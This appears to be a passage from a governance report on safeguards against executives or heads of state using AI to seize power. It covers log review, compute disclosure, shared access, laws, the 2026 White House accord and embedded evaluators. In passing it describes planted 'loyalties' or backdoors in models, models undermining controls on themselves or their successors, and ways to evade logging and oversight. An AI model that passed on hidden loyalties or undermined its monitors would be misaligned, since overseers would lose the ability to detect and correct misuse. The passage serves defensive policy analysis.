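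A head of state cannot directly change a company's model but can press the company to supply a less restricted one. Anthropic and the US Department of War have already had such a dispute over restrictions on how the department could use AI, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. If the company did not agree, the government could instead remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

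### Logs that outsiders review

Reviewers who read logs over weeks could notice a pattern that a model would miss in one session. Forethought recommends recording the user's role and duties as well, so that reviewers could ask why, for example, a finance executive was studying the army's command structure. The logs would cover a developer's own staff, so reviewers would not have to read its customers' private messages.

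Logging could expose copies diverted to a secret purpose, or large amounts of compute used on a few hard problems. Suppose plotters at OpenAI used 700 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.04 per cent, and reviewers sampled log entries at random in proportion to the compute they represented. The reviewers would need about 7,300 entries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the plotters' entries. If only one in a hundred of those entries looked suspicious, the reviewers would need about 730,000 for the same chance of seeing a suspicious one. AI systems could read that many, but they might come from the same company as the model under review.

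An executive could switch off or edit logs kept only inside the company. If the system automatically sent the logs to several outside bodies, the executive could still stop the transfers, but reviewers at those bodies would notice the gap. A head of state might classify the logs or give orders to reviewers in the executive branch. Reviewers who answered to the legislature or the courts would be harder to silence.

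### Disclosure of who uses the compute

Forethought also wants AI companies to disclose who uses their systems, for what and with how much compute. Trusted outsiders, including officials, legislators from all the major parties, independent auditors and government institutes that test AI, would get the details, and the public would get a redacted version. The outsiders could look for a large internal project that nobody had explained. A training gate would miss such a project if it used only existing models.

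A plot could still be too small to stand out, since a project that used 700 chips might be hidden in a general category such as "research". Independent auditors would also have to check the figures, because the staff who compiled them could report to the executive under suspicion. A president could not falsify a company's accounts without help, but could exempt government projects on national security grounds.

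Forethought suggests having AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would not depend on the company's summary, but they would fail if the plotters could retrain the model or block its messages.

### Capabilities shared with several bodies

A training gate doesn't affect a small group's exclusive control of an approved model, but sharing access would weaken that control. Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities. It says companies should give models that are good at strategy to the public or, if that is too dangerous, to their staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments. They should give hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the models that are best at AI research, so that an executive could not use techniques nobody else understood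 to hide a loyalty in a model. Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, but few people should have them. Wider sharing makes a coup harder but gives terrorists and hostile states more opportunities to obtain dangerous abilities.

Anthropic already shares Claude Mythos Preview selectively in this way. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had limited it to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and was adding 150 organisations. This lets more defenders repair their software, but it doesn't give an opposition party a strategic adviser as good as the president's. Anthropic also chose the partners, so its head could presumably deny them access to the next model.

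A government can have the same effect by blocking a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Such a block may protect the public from misuse, but the developer's staff, and perhaps some officials, would still have access to a model that others could not use.

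Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that this would be harder if the safeguards cost little and many people understood their purpose. Safeguards that several institutions control would also last longer than those in a company's internal policy.

### What the law requires

Few binding laws in 2026 govern what happens inside an AI company. SB 53's risk assessments cover internal use, and the EU's AI Act may also cover it. If Ord is right that the Act's oversight begins only when a model goes on the EU market, a company could delay its duties under the Act by keeping its best model off that market.

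By August, ARI counted three states with laws on frontier safety plans. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but an audit is only as strict as the standard the auditor applies. In an earlier article, ARI wrote that no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan did nothing to stop an executive from misusing a model.

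President Trump signed an order in June that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order covers models awaiting release, so an executive who kept a model inside the company could avoid the request. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary.

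The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have more power to uncover internal conduct. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC's investigation of several AI companies will compel executives to testify and produce documents. But the investigation concerns practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, so it might find evidence of a plot to seize power only by chance. The FTC's chairman is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, so it is doubtful that the agency would restrain a president.

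### What companies have promised

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal use more directly, but it is voluntary. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

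The accord names hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. An executive who deliberately used a model to seize power would not fit easily into any of these categories. A board committee might still help if it could dismiss the executive, but the auditor could warn it only about matters the company had agreed to include.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by pledging to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*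 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo's work could reveal a model secretly passing on a loyalty to its successor, since that is one way of undermining the successor's controls. But neither group's task includes finding out what executives use the models for.

The groups' access is also narrower than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee from telling Apollo that an executive had misused a model.

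OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so outsiders can judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

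Congress could make some of these promises legally binding. Amodei has called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and risk assessments before internal use. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what Democrats will do about AI.

### Regulating the company

Regulators could also impose duties on a company based on its size, whatever model it trains or uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that these duties could begin when a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. It estimates that five to ten American firms were developing frontier models. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, basing a developer's duties on both its revenue and its training compute.

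Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. Regulators have to decide whether to count runs that fail and restart, or experiments that don't improve the model. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, regulators would have to gate ordinary use or define training differently. A spending rule avoids these questions, and a company would find it hard to stay below the limit by changing how it trained.

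The main advantage for preventing a power grab is that the duties would continue between training runs. A regulator could require controls on internal use even if the company never trained another frontier model, as long as it kept spending enough. The authors suggest that regulation might cover how companies protect secret algorithms and watch for insiders who sabotage safety systems. They don't say how strict the rules should be, which would determine whether the rules restrained a chief executive or only the staff below.

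The rule would miss small organisations that started from open weights. Thomson Reuters' retraining project cost $40 million, less than half the $100 million in compute that a vetoed California bill would have required for a model to be covered. A spending threshold meant for the five to ten largest developers would probably be far higher.

### When the state is the actor

Rules on AI companies do little to restrain a government that runs models itself. A ministry with open-weight models and its own chips might spend too little on development for the rules to cover it, and a law about businesses might not apply to a ministry. If the regulator answered to the president, the rules could even help the president carry out a coup. The president could use an investigation to make a company supply an obedient model, and leave the government's own use of AI unexamined.

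LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress must consent to major uses of AI by the executive branch, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Unlike a gate on training runs, a vote would let legislators object before a president used AI to replace soldiers or officials who might refuse an order.

The strength of a rule requiring Congress to approve major deployments would depend on who controlled Congress. From January 2027 a Republican president would need the consent of Democratic majorities, but a president with a loyal majority could treat the vote as a formality. Legislators would also have to define a major deployment, because otherwise a government could avoid the vote by replacing its staff with AI one office at a time.

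Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies, so that a loyalty planted in one company's AI could not affect every system. It also recommends preventing any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. A president could try to waive these rules during a war or an arms race, when commanders would most want orders to move quickly.
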